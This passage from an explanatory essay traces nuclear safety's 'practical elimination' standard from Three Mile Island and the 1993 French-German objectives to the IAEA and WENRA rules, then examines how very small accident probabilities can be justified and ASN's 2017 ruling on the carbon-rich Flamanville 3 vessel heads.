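# "Practical elimination" in nuclear safety and its lessons for AI risk

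## Severe reactor accidents and the origin of the idea, 1979 to 1999

Practical elimination is a standard of proof in nuclear safety. The designer of a reactor must show that an accident with an unacceptable release of radioactivity is either physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely to arise. Regulators reserve the standard for accidents whose consequences no reasonable measure could limit once they began. French and German safety experts put the phrase into a joint text in 1993. It has since entered the design standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safety standards many countries use as a basis for their own rules.

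### How a core melts, and what holds the radioactivity in

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms, and control rods can stop that chain reaction within seconds. But the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep releasing energy, which engineers call decay heat. Jacquemain, in *Nuclear power reactor core melt accidents*, a 2015 handbook from the French nuclear safety institute IRSN, puts decay heat one hour after shutdown at about 1.5% of the reactor's heat output during operation. In a French reactor with an electrical output of 900 megawatts, that is 40 megawatts of heat after an hour, and it is still 16 megawatts after a day.

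Cooling must remove that heat. If it fails for long enough, the water around the fuel boils off, and the fuel rods heat up until the fuel and its metal tubes melt. This is called core melt, or a severe accident. The tubes are mostly zirconium, which reacts with steam when very hot and gives off hydrogen, so a melting core also fills the building around it with an explosive gas.

Four barriers normally separate the radioactive material from the outside world: the fuel material, the tubes around it, the closed cooling circuit and the containment, a sealed building around the reactor. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the IAEA, listed them in the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996). A core melt destroys the first two barriers and may breach the third by melting through the steel vessel that holds the core, which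 would leave only the containment.

The containment can fail in different ways. Steam may slowly build up pressure inside, or the melt may gradually erode the concrete floor, and in both cases the operators have some time to act. A hydrogen detonation could break the building at once. Radioactive material could also go around the containment, for instance through broken tubes in a steam generator, where the reactor's cooling water runs close to a circuit that leaves the building. Engineers call this a bypass. During some maintenance work, the containment is open. Early failure and bypass are the worst cases because they leave less time for radioactive particles to settle inside the building and for the authorities to evacuate people.

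Current standards define early and large releases by what emergency services can still do, without specifying an amount of radioactivity. The IAEA's 2024 safety guide, *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*, defines an early release as one that requires off-site protective measures that are unlikely to be fully effective in time. It defines a large release as one for which measures limited in time and area are not enough. The texts of the 1990s dealt with releases that were both large and early, while later standards cover releases that are either large or early.

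### Five levels of defence and two kinds of analysis

Defence in depth is the general scheme for protecting the barriers themselves. It uses successive levels of equipment and procedures, each of which acts when the one before it fails. INSAG ranked these levels as follows.

| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, high quality in construction and operation |
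| 2 | Detect failures and bring abnormal operation under control | Control, limiting and protection systems |
| 3 | Control the accidents assumed in the design | Engineered safety features, accident procedures |
| 4 | Stop a severe accident from progressing and limit its consequences | Complementary measures, accident management |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a significant release | Emergency response off the site |

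The levels give the most protection when they are independent of each other. If three safeguards each fail once in a hundred demands and nothing links their failures, all three fail together once in a million demands, even though none of them is that reliable alone. INSAG pointed out that with several independent levels, each part needs only moderate reliability, which engineers can check against experience. If there are fewer levels, or the levels share a weakness, each part must be so reliable that hardly any data on its failures exist.

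Engineers examine a design in two ways. Deterministic analysis starts from an assumed accident and calculates what happens, regardless of how likely the accident is. Probabilistic safety assessment estimates how often accidents occur by combining the failure rates of parts, people and barriers. INSAG valued the second method for finding weak points but acknowledged that it deals poorly with software, some kinds of human error, the influence of an organisation's culture, and single causes that disable several systems at once.

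Both kinds of analysis feed into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. INSAG used the term "safety demonstration", and one of its rules foreshadows practical elimination. Under this rule, the designer must either analyze the consequences of each single event that could start an accident or exclude that event from consideration. To exclude a potentially serious event, the designer must have very reliable preventive measures and convincingly demonstrate their reliability.

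### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The first generation of designers counted core melt itself among the excluded events. In the preface to Jacquemain, Jacques Repussard, then the head of IRSN, recalls that in the 1960s they considered it impossible because of their design margins and duplicated safety systems. They therefore built in nothing to reduce its effects.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 disproved them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the sequence in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. At about four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve opened as pressure rose in the cooling circuit, both as they should. The valve then stuck open, but the control room instruments indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped as steam.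 No gauge measured the water level over the core, so the operators relied on the level in a tank called the pressurizer, which read high. Fearing that the tank would fill completely, they cut back the emergency cooling water. They had also switched off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The core ran dry and overheated.

About half of the reactor core melted in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but according to the NRC, the containment stayed intact and held almost all of the radioactive material. The NRC contrasts the accident with Chernobyl on this point. The roughly two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray.

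Designers could draw two opposing lessons from the accident. A chain of ordinary faults had caused an accident that was supposed to be impossible, and the operators had made it worse by acting sensibly on misleading information. But a strong containment building had kept the effects on the public minor, even though the reactor was ruined. Research on severe accidents expanded and, according to INSAG, showed that in most cases a substantial time passes between the first fault and the point where core damage becomes unavoidable, which gives prepared staff time to prevent it. Utilities added procedures and equipment to help them do so, and the NRC tightened its requirements for operator training, instruments and emergency planning.

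Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was a different kind of accident. In April 1986 the operators lost control of the chain reaction, and a surge of power wrecked the reactor. The reactor had no full containment building. *Nuclear Incidents*, a short public account of Three Mile Island, says in passing that the accident would have been far less severe with one. INSAG drew mostly organisational lessons, about the need for an effective regulator and a safety culture. It also pointed to contamination that lasts for years and to the role of off-site emergency planning.

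Western engineers had some reason to think that their own reactors could not repeat the Chernobyl accident. In a pressurised water reactor, the type that France and Germany were planning to build, the chain reaction weakens as the fuel and water heat up, whereas in the Soviet design a loss of cooling water could strengthen it. But pressurised water reactors rely partly on boron dissolved in the water to absorb neutrons, and in 1996 INSAG reported studies that had found ways for water without boron to enter the core and restart the reaction. Designers later had to rule out such surges as well.

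### The French-German objectives of 1993

Chernobyl had shown how much harm a large release could do, and the industry wanted to sell reactors again. In September 1991 a conference in Vienna asked the IAEA to have a small group of experts develop safety principles for future designs. France and Germany were already developing their own. *Recent Developments in Engineered or Inherent Safety*, by Ruess and Watteau, reports that the manufacturers Siemens and Framatome and their joint company Nuclear Power International were designing a European Pressurized Water Reactor, the EPR, with the French utility EDF and several German utilities as its likely first customers. Because the same design was meant for both countries, it needed rules that both regulators would accept.

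Frisch and Gros describe how these came about in *Status of the Harmonisation Process of the French and German Licensing Requirements*. They worked for the two countries' technical safety organisations, GRS in Germany and IPSN (the forerunner of IRSN) in France. The regulators set up a joint steering committee in January 1990. GRS and IPSN then spent about two years, in seven working groups, learning each other's thinking. German rules specified many design details in advance, while the French preferred a few fundamental rules and judged solutions case by case. The two organisations drafted common positions, the standing expert committees of both countries debated them in joint meetings, and the steering committee adopted the result in June 1993.

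It contained three main objectives for future reactors:

- Core melt should become rarer still.
- Designers should "practically eliminate" accidents that could lead to large early releases. Where they could not call such an accident physically impossible, they had to "design it out".
- If the core melted at low pressure, the largest conceivable release should require only very limited protective measures: no permanent relocation, no emergency evacuation beyond the immediate vicinity, limited sheltering and no long-term restrictions on food.

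Frisch and Gros present the third objective as the main novelty because it meant planning for core melt at the design stage, whereas operating plants had only added measures against it afterwards. Why not design the containment to handle every core melt?

IRSN's *The “practical elimination” approach of accident situations for water-cooled nuclear power reactors* (2020) explains that where a plant combines a large amount of radioactive material with enough energy to disperse it, no design can keep the consequences acceptable in every case. Engineers can build equipment to cope with a slow rise in pressure and show that it works, because they have time and can predict its course fairly well. For a violent event that breaks the containment within moments, they saw no realistic equipment that would limit the release and no way to prove that any such equipment would work, so the only option was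 to prevent the event. The term includes "practically" because nobody can strictly prove that an accident will never happen unless it is physically impossible. The designer therefore takes all reasonable precautions, and the safety authority has to agree that they suffice.

Melting at high pressure is an example of what this meant in hardware. The cooling circuit of a pressurised water reactor normally runs at 155 bar. If the vessel failed near that pressure, it would spray molten fuel into the containment and could heat the air inside violently enough to break the building. In July 1994, the French and German experts recommended relief valves large enough to bring the pressure down to 15 to 20 bar before the vessel failed, rather than a building that could survive a high-pressure failure. The containment could handle an accident at the lower pressure. The EPR's designers added a valve solely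 for this purpose. The experts then insisted that it work even without outside power or any diesel generator, and that it stay open once opened.

They were wary of proving such things by numbers alone. They suggested a core melt frequency from causes inside the plant of one in a million per year with the reactor at power, and another one in a million for shutdown, but only as a guide for designers. They also warned that a safety system made of several identical trains probably could not be shown to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however many trains it had.

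The 1993 approach is worrying because the designers of the 1960s had also declared an accident out of the question and then made no provision for it. The newer approach is more careful, since it specifies the accidents and requires both a justification for ruling them out and protection against every other core melt. But it places the heaviest burden of proof on the accidents against which the plant has no further protection if the proof is wrong. IRSN cautions against applying the label to other accidents merely because a designer has provided nothing to limit their consequences.

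### INSAG-12 and the international aim

The idea spread through INSAG. In 1996 the group wrote that designers of advanced reactors would show, by deterministic and probabilistic means, that severe accidents with early containment failure and large releases were "essentially eliminated". In 1999 it adopted the French-German wording in INSAG-12, the IAEA's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants 75-INSAG-3 Rev. 1*, a revision of a 1988 text. The 1993 objectives came first, although *Defence in Depth and Practical Elimination of Early and Large Releases*, by Modro, Bajs and Lyubarski, credits INSAG-12 with introducing the concept.

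Paragraph 27 of INSAG-12, which IRSN reproduces, gives the targets. Existing plants should have severe core damage less than about once in 10,000 years of operation (10⁻⁴ per plant per year), and accident management measures could make large releases requiring a rapid off-site response at least ten times rarer. The goal for future plants was severe core damage no more than once in 100,000 years of operation (10⁻⁵). Across the 58 reactors France was running in 2015, the first figure would mean one damaged core in about 170 years and the second one in about 1,700.

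*Whither Safety* (2009), a chapter from a nuclear engineering course, reports that most national regulators adopted these core-damage figures as a minimum. INSAG had considered the 1999 figure for future plants achievable since 1988, and in 1996 it added that much smaller values would be difficult to validate with the methods and operating experience of the time.

The same paragraph sets a separate objective for future plants, the practical elimination of accident sequences that could lead to large early releases. For late containment failure, designers were instead to analyse the accidents realistically and ensure that the consequences would require only limited protective measures. INSAG gave no frequency below which a sequence would count as practically eliminated.

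## What the rule requires, and the dispute over very small probabilities, 2000 to 2019

INSAG-12 made practical elimination an international aim in 1999 without specifying how rare an accident had to be. Over the next two decades, regulators turned the aim into a requirement but still refused to define it by a number alone. They had a good statistical reason, because nobody can observe enough reactors for long enough to confirm frequencies as low as those designers calculate.

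### From an aim to a requirement

In 2000 the French advisory committee on reactors and a group of German experts adopted technical guidelines for the next generation of pressurised water reactors. The guidelines repeated the 1993 objective and added a rule about how to prove it had been met. As IRSN quotes them, practical elimination is "a matter of judgement" and each type of accident needs its own assessment. A designer cannot demonstrate it "by compliance with a general 'cut-off' probabilistic value", so calculating a frequency and comparing it with a threshold would not be enough.

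In a 2004 guide on containment design, the IAEA asked that a new plant's containment stay intact and leaktight in every severe accident that the designer could not practically eliminate. Classifying an accident as practically eliminated therefore directly affected the design of the building, because the containment did not have to survive that accident.

The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) published seven safety objectives for new reactors in November 2010. WENRA's *Safety of new NPP designs* (2013) explains how designers should meet them. The objective for core melt went further than the French-German one by requiring designers to practically eliminate core melts that would lead to early *or* large releases. The rule therefore covered a slow release that contaminated a wide area for decades, even if everyone had time to leave. WENRA also applied the objective to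 fuel in storage pools.

The IAEA made practical elimination a requirement in SSR-2/1, its 2012 standard for the design of nuclear power plants, which it revised in 2016. The standard does not bind member states. France put the same test into law in February 2012 without using the phrase. Under the French order, operators must prove that accidents with large releases that develop too fast for the public to be protected are physically impossible or, failing that, extremely improbable "with a high level of confidence".

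The European Union amended its Nuclear Safety Directive in 2014, and member states must now require that new nuclear installations be designed with the objective of avoiding early releases and large releases. WENRA traces this requirement to its own core melt objective. In 2015 the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety adopted the same objective for new plants in the Vienna Declaration.

### What Fukushima changed

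Regulators were still working on these texts when an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. The water flooded the emergency generators, cooling failed, and the cores of three reactors melted. The tsunami had disabled several safeguards at once, exposing the kind of shared weakness INSAG had warned about in 1996.

WENRA had done most of the work for its 2013 report before the Fukushima accident, but it added a chapter on the lessons. It pointed out that an external hazard, unlike most faults inside a plant, can strike the whole site at once, including backup systems, and can keep people from intervening. Designers were to consider rare and severe hazards beyond the plant's general design basis, and to practically eliminate any core melts from such hazards that would lead to early or large releases. In 2014 WENRA revised its reference levels for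 existing reactors in light of the accident.

The revised SSR-2/1 requires a safety margin for the equipment that ultimately prevents an early or large release, in case a natural hazard is worse than the designers assumed. It also requires plants to be able to use mobile equipment to restore electrical power, remove heat from the containment and keep water over spent fuel. The IAEA attributes the rules on mobile equipment to the experience of Fukushima.

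Its 2024 guide acknowledges that engineers cannot always be confident about how often a natural hazard of a given size occurs. In such cases, it advises them to add an adequate margin to the plant's design instead of matching sizes to frequencies. This advice covers hazards like the tsunami that caused the Fukushima accident.

### Two ways to meet the definition

SSR-2/1 counts an accident as practically eliminated if it is physically impossible, or if it can be considered extremely unlikely with a high level of confidence. WENRA and the IAEA prefer a demonstration of physical impossibility. The IAEA's guide calls for proof that the laws of nature rule the accident out, and the proof may not depend on operators or on active components such as pumps. WENRA gives the example of a crane that can lift a load only 5 metres and therefore cannot drop it from 10 metres. Few real cases are so simple,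 and WENRA warns that some claims of impossibility depend on assumptions, for instance about inspections.

Most demonstrations therefore need the second route, which requires both an extremely low estimated frequency and high confidence in that estimate. Suppose a designer's best estimate for an accident is once in 10 million years, but the uncertainties allow anything from once in a billion years to once in 10,000 years. The best estimate may count as extremely unlikely, but the designer could hardly claim high confidence in it. WENRA asks designers to evaluate the uncertainties in their data and methods and to check that a small change in conditions would not suddenly make the outcome much worse.

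The IAEA adds that where a country or designer has set a target frequency for releases, the combined frequency of all the accident sequences must stay within it. Ten sequences that each occur once in 10 million years add up to one accident in a million years.

Neither organisation defines "extremely unlikely" numerically, and neither accepts a demonstration that consists only of meeting a probability target. Even when the estimated probability is very low, WENRA wants the designer to add any further protection that is reasonably practicable. For some of its expectations, the utility must adopt a measure unless it can show that the effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain in safety. The IAEA likewise does not accept a low probability of core melt as a reason for not protecting the containment against it.

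### What operating experience can prove

Suppose that a certain accident happens at random, at a constant average rate of λ per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The probability of seeing no such accident in N reactor-years is e^(−λN). If none has happened, the usual 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which this probability falls to 5%:

e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/N ≈ 3/N

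Showing from experience alone that the rate is below 1 in 10 million per year requires 3/N to be no greater than 10⁻⁷, which means 30 million reactor-years without an accident. The world's commercial reactors have accumulated roughly 20,000. The 400 or so reactors in operation would take about 75,000 years to reach 30 million. Even 20,000 reactor-years with no accidents would show only that the rate is below about 1 in 6,700 per year.

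Counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima, there has been about one core melt per 4,000 reactor-years, or one per 6,700 if Fukushima counts once. INSAG's target for existing plants was less than one per 10,000 reactor-years. These accidents are too few to prove that the world's reactors missed the target, since about two would be expected at exactly that rate, and three could easily happen by chance.

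Designers calculate much lower frequencies. Downer and Ramana (2020) report in *Empires built on sand* that the French manufacturer Areva estimated one core damage event in 1.6 million years per reactor for its EPR. Westinghouse, the manufacturer of the AP1000, an American design, calculated one core melt in 2.4 million years and one large release in 27 million.

Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, used Bayesian statistics to compare the industry's calculated accident frequencies with the accident record, and concluded that the record rules out the calculated frequencies with very high confidence. The result held when Raju allowed for reasonable differences in safety standards between periods and regions. But none of the reactors that melted down was an EPR or an AP1000. The accident record is therefore better evidence against the industry's method of calculation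 than against any particular new design. A new design could be much safer than older reactors and still less safe than its designers calculate.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a figure such as once in 10 million years holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory may be flawed, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculation. They used risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case, but the point applies to any very small probability. The full probability of an accident has two parts:

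P(accident) = P(accident if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(accident if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose that a designer claims a risk of 1 in 10 million per year. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the real risk is 1 in 1,000 per year. Then:

(10⁻⁷ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is about 1.1 in a million, 11 times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. If the designer refined the analysis and claimed 1 in a billion, the total would fall only to about 1.0 in a million. A proof of physical impossibility would not lower it further if the proof were just as likely to be wrong. Preferring physical impossibility makes sense only because a short argument from the laws of nature is less likely to contain a mistake than a long chain of failure rates.

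The inputs to this calculation are guesses. Nobody has measured how often safety arguments for reactors fail, and some errors make a plant look more dangerous than it is. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw and a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk if there is one, the correction would be small. A regulator therefore cannot use the formula to find a plant's true risk, but can use it to see which kinds of extra work would help. Independent review can lower the chance of a flaw. A further safeguard can help even if the argument is wrong. If it cut the risk under a flawed argument from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the total in the first example would fall to about 1.1 in 10 million. This strongly supports WENRA's demand that designers add practicable protection even when the estimated probability is already very low.

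### Can anyone know that a reactor is this safe?

Downer and Ramana object more radically that nobody can know such figures. Engineers can count failures in service for most machines, but for severe reactor accidents they have to infer the failure rate from tests of components and models of how the components interact. The lower the rate they claim, the closer to perfect those tests and models must be, yet reactors are complicated and must run for decades under conditions nobody can fully test in advance. Designers also use the same knowledge to build the reactor and to predict how it will fail, so a gap in that knowledge can both make the reactor less safe and make the prediction wrong.

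Their objection also applies to the second route, which pairs a frequency with a level of confidence. They imagine experts who are 99.9999999% certain that a reactor will not fail over some period but only 80% certain that this figure is correct. They call this almost nonsensical because, without service data, the first figure is already a statement of confidence.

That goes too far, because an engineer can reasonably believe that a type of valve has a long-run failure rate and be unsure what it is. But anyone deciding whether to build a plant has to combine the two kinds of uncertainty, as in the formula above. A 20% chance that the calculated figure is wrong could easily add more to the total probability of an accident than the figure itself does. Low confidence in the figure therefore raises the probability that a decision-maker should assign to the accident, and a regulator cannot treat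 it as a minor reservation about an otherwise reassuring number.

Downer and Ramana's main example is the NRC's approval of the AP1000. In an emergency, water from a tank on the roof of the reactor's outer concrete building would run down over the steel containment inside, and air flowing through openings in the building would carry the heat away. John Ma, a structural engineer who had worked at the NRC since its founding in 1974, formally objected to the design of the outer building. One of the two types of prefabricated module, intended for about 60% of the building's walls, had proved too brittle in a test from the American Concrete Institute's code. Westinghouse could not perform another of the code's tests on either type at its facilities, so it used computer simulations instead.

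The NRC replied that the institute had not developed the failed test for this kind of module, that earthquakes mainly load the walls in a different direction, and that the simulations included conservative margins. Ma answered that a new design called for more caution, and that nobody could tell whether a margin was conservative without the understanding of the structure that the missing test should have provided. The NRC conceded that changes to satisfy him would make the building more robust, but it held that it had no power to require them, and the approval stood.

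The NRC may have been right about the engineering, and one disputed approval does not prove that the AP1000's figures are wrong. But Downer and Ramana are right that procedure ended the dispute before evidence had settled it, and nobody could tell from a figure of one large release in 27 million years that there had been a dispute. Under WENRA's approach, Westinghouse would instead have had to answer whether the stronger building was reasonably practicable.

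One objection to Downer and Ramana's critique is that it would condemn all engineering, since bridges and aircraft also depend on tests and models. They answer that experience usually exposes mistakes in other fields, whereas reactors never accumulate enough of it to test the very low rates that designers claim. A better objection is that the rules on practical elimination already reflect much of their case. IRSN warns that the models and assumptions behind a probabilistic assessment can strongly affect its results, and the IAEA allows such assessments only to support engineering and deterministic analysis.

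This does not fully answer the objection, because deterministic analysis also relies on tests and models. A designer who takes the second route still has to claim that the accident is very unlikely. A regulator can, however, check whether the designer looked for every way the accident could happen and took all reasonable precautions against it. "Practically eliminated" is therefore easier to defend as a judgement about that work than as a measurement of the remaining risk.

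### "Eliminated", "large" and the limits of the rule

The word "eliminated" suggests more certainty than such a judgement can support, and people may act as if it were literally true. Downer and Ramana report that US authorities plan evacuation zones and stocks of medicine for minor leaks but not for the most serious accidents, which the NRC treats as "hypothetical".

The IAEA rejects that inference. It states in its guide that practical elimination does not remove the need for emergency planning, the fifth level of defence in depth. An evacuation plan is one of the few protections that can still help when the safety argument turns out to be wrong. IRSN likewise treats any agreement that an accident is practically eliminated as provisional, because the agreement reflects the knowledge and technology of its time. IRSN suggests looking for further improvements in later safety reviews.

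The standards set no threshold for how much radioactivity makes a release "large". According to the IAEA, some countries define an early release for each site, based on how quickly protective measures could work there, while others call a release "large" only if it is far above the limits they accept for a core melt.

In 2008 WENRA members asked their working group to consider numerical goals, but the 2010 objectives remained qualitative. The 2013 report interpreted them using distances. After a core melt that the designer has not practically eliminated, nobody should have to evacuate beyond about 3 kilometres from the plant, or shelter or take iodine tablets beyond about 5 kilometres. WENRA found it hard to set limits for doses or contaminated food because countries calculate them differently. Two regulators could therefore disagree about whether the same release is large, and so about whether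 the designer has to practically eliminate the accident that causes it.

They could also disagree about slow accidents. WENRA's *Practical Elimination Applied to New NPP designs*, published in 2019, divides the relevant scenarios into three types:

| Type | Course of the accident | Example | Countries that apply practical elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One event leads directly to severe fuel damage and early containment failure | The reactor vessel ruptures | All WENRA countries |
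| II | A severe accident sets off something that breaks the containment early | Hydrogen detonates | All WENRA countries |
| III | The containment fails late in a severe accident | The melt penetrates the concrete base | Some WENRA countries |

IRSN opposes calling late containment failure "practically eliminated" because it wants designers to install equipment that limits such slow releases. Under WENRA's 2013 report, a design need not include measures to limit the consequences of a practically eliminated accident, so using the label more narrowly can require more of designers.

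IRSN makes one exception, for fuel melting in spent fuel pools, which French plants keep outside the containment. It accepts practical elimination for these accidents even though they develop slowly and it considers equipment to limit the release technically conceivable. This is hard to reconcile with its general rule that practical elimination is for accidents whose consequences no realistic equipment could limit.

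WENRA's 2019 report covers only new power plants. For existing ones, the EU directive uses the objective as a reference point for reasonably practicable improvements. Most of the world's operating reactors predate these rules, so their designers never had to meet the full standard.

The report also leaves out security, including sabotage. The 2013 report had covered one kind of attack, the deliberate crash of a commercial aircraft, in a separate chapter. Estimates of how often equipment fails by chance are of little use for assessing sabotage, because a saboteur could disable several independent safeguards on purpose.

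## How designers show it, and the test at Flamanville, 2014 to 2026

For years, designers had to demonstrate practical elimination with little advice on how to do it. In 2017, Modro and colleagues complained that they could find no specific guidelines and not enough experience to draw on. The IAEA's 2024 guide, SSG-88, filled much of this gap with a procedure and examples. By then, France had already faced a hard case at Flamanville 3, its first EPR. The safety case assumed that the reactor vessel could not break, but tests in 2014 showed that parts of the vessel were made of steel that did not meet requirements.

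### Listing the accidents

Designers start by listing accidents, which the IAEA advises them to identify in two ways. Working from the top down, they ask what could break or bypass the containment, such as a hydrogen explosion, and how it could come about. Working from the bottom up, they go through every event sequence that could end in a severe accident and check what it would do to the containment. The bottom-up search is broader, so it can catch sequences that the top-down search missed. Both searches have to cover every operating mode, including refuelling with the containment open, and every building that stores fuel.

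Since this produces far too many sequences to analyse one by one, designers group them into five types:

| Type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Immediate core damage that leads to early containment failure | The reactor vessel ruptures; the chain reaction runs away |
| Early containment failure | Molten fuel sprays out at high pressure; a large steam explosion; a hydrogen explosion |
| Late containment failure | The melt penetrates the concrete base; heat removal from the containment fails for a long time |
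| Bypass of the containment, or core melt while it is open | Steam generator tubes break; coolant leaks out through a connected system |
| Severe damage to fuel in a storage pool | The pool loses the water that covers the fuel |

Designers do not have to practically eliminate every accident in the table. For instance, reasonable equipment could limit the consequences if the melt attacked the concrete base, and in some bypass accidents enough radioactive material would stay inside the plant to limit the release. The IAEA lets designers treat such cases as ordinary severe accidents if they show that the protection works and is reliable enough. It does not let them leave out an accident just because it seems unlikely, since that is what they are supposed to prove.

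### Choosing the protection and proving that it works

The IAEA wants designers to start this work early, while they can still change the layout of the plant, and to return to it as their analyses reveal weaknesses. When choosing safety equipment, they should consider how fast the accident would develop, whether industry can build the equipment, and what harm it could do by operating at the wrong moment. They should also record why they preferred one option to another. The systems that supply a safety device with electricity or cooling must be as reliable as the device, unless it can work without them.

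Designers should rely on operators as little as possible. Where they cannot avoid it, they have to examine what operators would see in the control room, how much time they would have, and whether people could reach the equipment. The demonstration would be weaker if people had to work in harsh conditions near the reactor.

Designers then demonstrate each case separately. They can prove physical impossibility in only a few cases, because the proof cannot rely on active equipment or operator actions. The reason, according to IRSN, is that any active component has some chance of failing. Designers can therefore base a claim of impossibility on a tank too small to hold a dangerous amount of water without boron, but not on a valve that shuts off the water.

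For most accidents, the designer starts with deterministic analysis, using realistic assumptions where possible. Experiments on melting cores are scarce and the physics is complicated, so engineers often cannot quantify the uncertainty and instead vary their assumptions to see whether the conclusion still holds. They also have to judge whether the plant has enough lines of defence and whether these are robust and independent. Probabilities support this judgement. IRSN finds them useful for discovering combinations of failures that the deterministic analysis missed, such as a human error together with the loss of a shared power supply.

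The demonstration must also stay valid for as long as the plant runs. A technician who leaves a valve in the wrong position can disable a safety device years before anyone needs it. The IAEA therefore asks for regular tests and inspections, and for checks after maintenance.

### Runaway reactions, molten fuel and steam

In light water reactors, which use ordinary water as their coolant, the chain reaction weakens as the core heats up. This effect, called negative feedback, is the main protection against a runaway reaction, and it needs no signal, motor or operator. The designer must show that it is strong enough for every possible combination of power, pressure, temperature and amount of neutron absorber.

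But a feedback that weakens the reaction when water heats up also strengthens it when cold water suddenly enters the core. Water without boron can cause a similar surge. The designer can show either that too little of such water could reach the core, or that the overall feedback would still limit the surge. The IAEA counts both as proofs of physical impossibility.

It requires less once the core has begun to melt. In some reactors the control rods would melt and run down while the fuel was still standing. If the operators then flooded the vessel with water that contained no boron, the chain reaction could restart. Designers only have to show that the plant's design and its procedures for severe accidents make this extremely unlikely.

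Whether molten fuel can spray out of a reactor at high pressure depends on how the reactor holds its fuel. Pressurised heavy water reactors keep it in many separate pressure tubes. If the fuel overheated badly, the tubes would fail and release the pressure before much of the core had melted, so the IAEA accepts that a high-pressure ejection is physically impossible in these reactors. A single large pressure vessel could stay intact and under pressure while the core melted inside it, which is why the French and German experts of the 1990s insisted on special relief valves.

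Valves are active equipment, so the designer can at best claim that the accident is extremely unlikely. The designer has to show by deterministic analysis that the pressure would fall far enough before the melt left the vessel. Standard reliability calculations can then be used to estimate how likely the valves are to open, including the chance that operators fail to act. An automatic system could open the valves by mistake and drain coolant from a healthy reactor. At Flamanville 3, according to IRSN, the operators open them by hand. They therefore need enough time and clear information, which the operators at Three Mile Island lacked.

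Molten fuel that drops into water can heat it so suddenly that the steam explodes. Researchers have studied such explosions extensively, but the IAEA concludes that designers cannot fully rule them out wherever melt might fall into water. The best protection is to keep melt and water apart. Some pressurised water reactors cool the reactor vessel from outside to keep the melt inside, while some newer designs have a core catcher, a separate structure that collects and cools the melt.

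Some boiling water reactors do the opposite and let the melt fall into a pool below the vessel, where it solidifies. Their designers must prove from the physics that no steam explosion there could break the containment. This is easier than proving that no explosion could happen, but it still depends on models of a process that the IAEA calls complex.

### Why the reactor vessel is different

If the reactor vessel suddenly burst, nothing would hold the core and its cooling water in place, and a pressure wave or flying fragments could damage the containment at the same moment. Engineers do not design any safety system to cope with this, so all the protection has to come from the first level of defence in depth. The designer therefore cannot make up for a mediocre vessel by adding independent safeguards.

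The IAEA therefore sets out what the designer must get right about the vessel itself. The steel needs the right composition and as few defects as possible, and it should tolerate those it has. Engineers must understand how defects grow. Operators must avoid conditions that strain the metal, such as sudden cooling under pressure, and be able to detect leaks. Inspections must continue from manufacture to the end of the plant's life. Engineers can also use measured properties of the steel to calculate the probability that a crack will spread, but this only supplements the other evidence. Some countries call the result "break preclusion" or "incredibility of failure" instead of practical elimination.

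### Too much carbon in the steel

EDF installed the vessel at Flamanville 3, in Normandy, in January 2014, according to World Nuclear News' *Flamanville EPR reaches full power*. IRSN's *Note on the assessment of the serviceability of the closure head* (2017) dates the discovery of the problem to the end of that year. French rules, tightened in 2005, required the manufacturer to test whether its process produced uniform steel. Mechanical tests on a full-size replica showed that it did not. The carbon content in the central part of the vessel's top and bottom heads reached 0.32% in places, above the expected maximum of 0.22%.

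Steel ingots cool unevenly, and carbon collects in some parts. The EPR's heads needed a larger ingot than those of earlier reactors, and Creusot Forge, which made them, did not remove enough of the carbon-rich steel. Too much carbon reduces toughness, the ability to stop a crack from spreading. The excess carbon also raised, by a few tens of degrees, the temperature below which the steel is brittle.

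The manufacturer, Areva NP, could not cut samples from the heads without ruining them, so it cut up three other domes made by the same process. Two were meant for top heads in the United States and Britain, and one for a bottom head in the United States. Areva NP argued that a sudden fracture needs a harmful flaw, insufficiently tough steel and a heavy load at the same time. It inspected the real heads for flaws, measured the toughness of the three domes, and calculated the greatest stresses that normal operation or an accident could cause. In these calculations, it assumed flaws larger than any its inspections could have missed.

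The French regulator at the time, ASN (2017), accepted the argument in an opinion of 10 October 2017. The inspections had found no flaws above the detection limit, and the steel was tough enough to provide the required safety margins. Laboratories independent of Areva had done most of the testing, and IRSN's calculations did not contradict the company's. But ASN found that Areva NP had not adequately assessed a known risk, even though techniques for eliminating it existed. It also found that the heads did not meet the legal requirement for technical qualification.

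ASN attached several conditions. EDF had to inspect the bottom head periodically for flaws in the 20 millimetres of steel nearest each surface, and the companies had to monitor how the steel aged under heat. Areva NP still had to confirm the load on the top head if a control rod shot out of the core. EDF could not use the top head after 31 December 2024.

Both heads had too much carbon and had passed the same kind of analysis, but the deadline applied only to the top head. EDF could keep checking the bottom head. The top head has many openings for control rods and instruments, and nobody could confirm that inspectors would be able to examine the steel around them. ASN accepted a few years without such inspections because it knew of no mechanism that would quickly create or enlarge a flaw.

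### What happened to the top head

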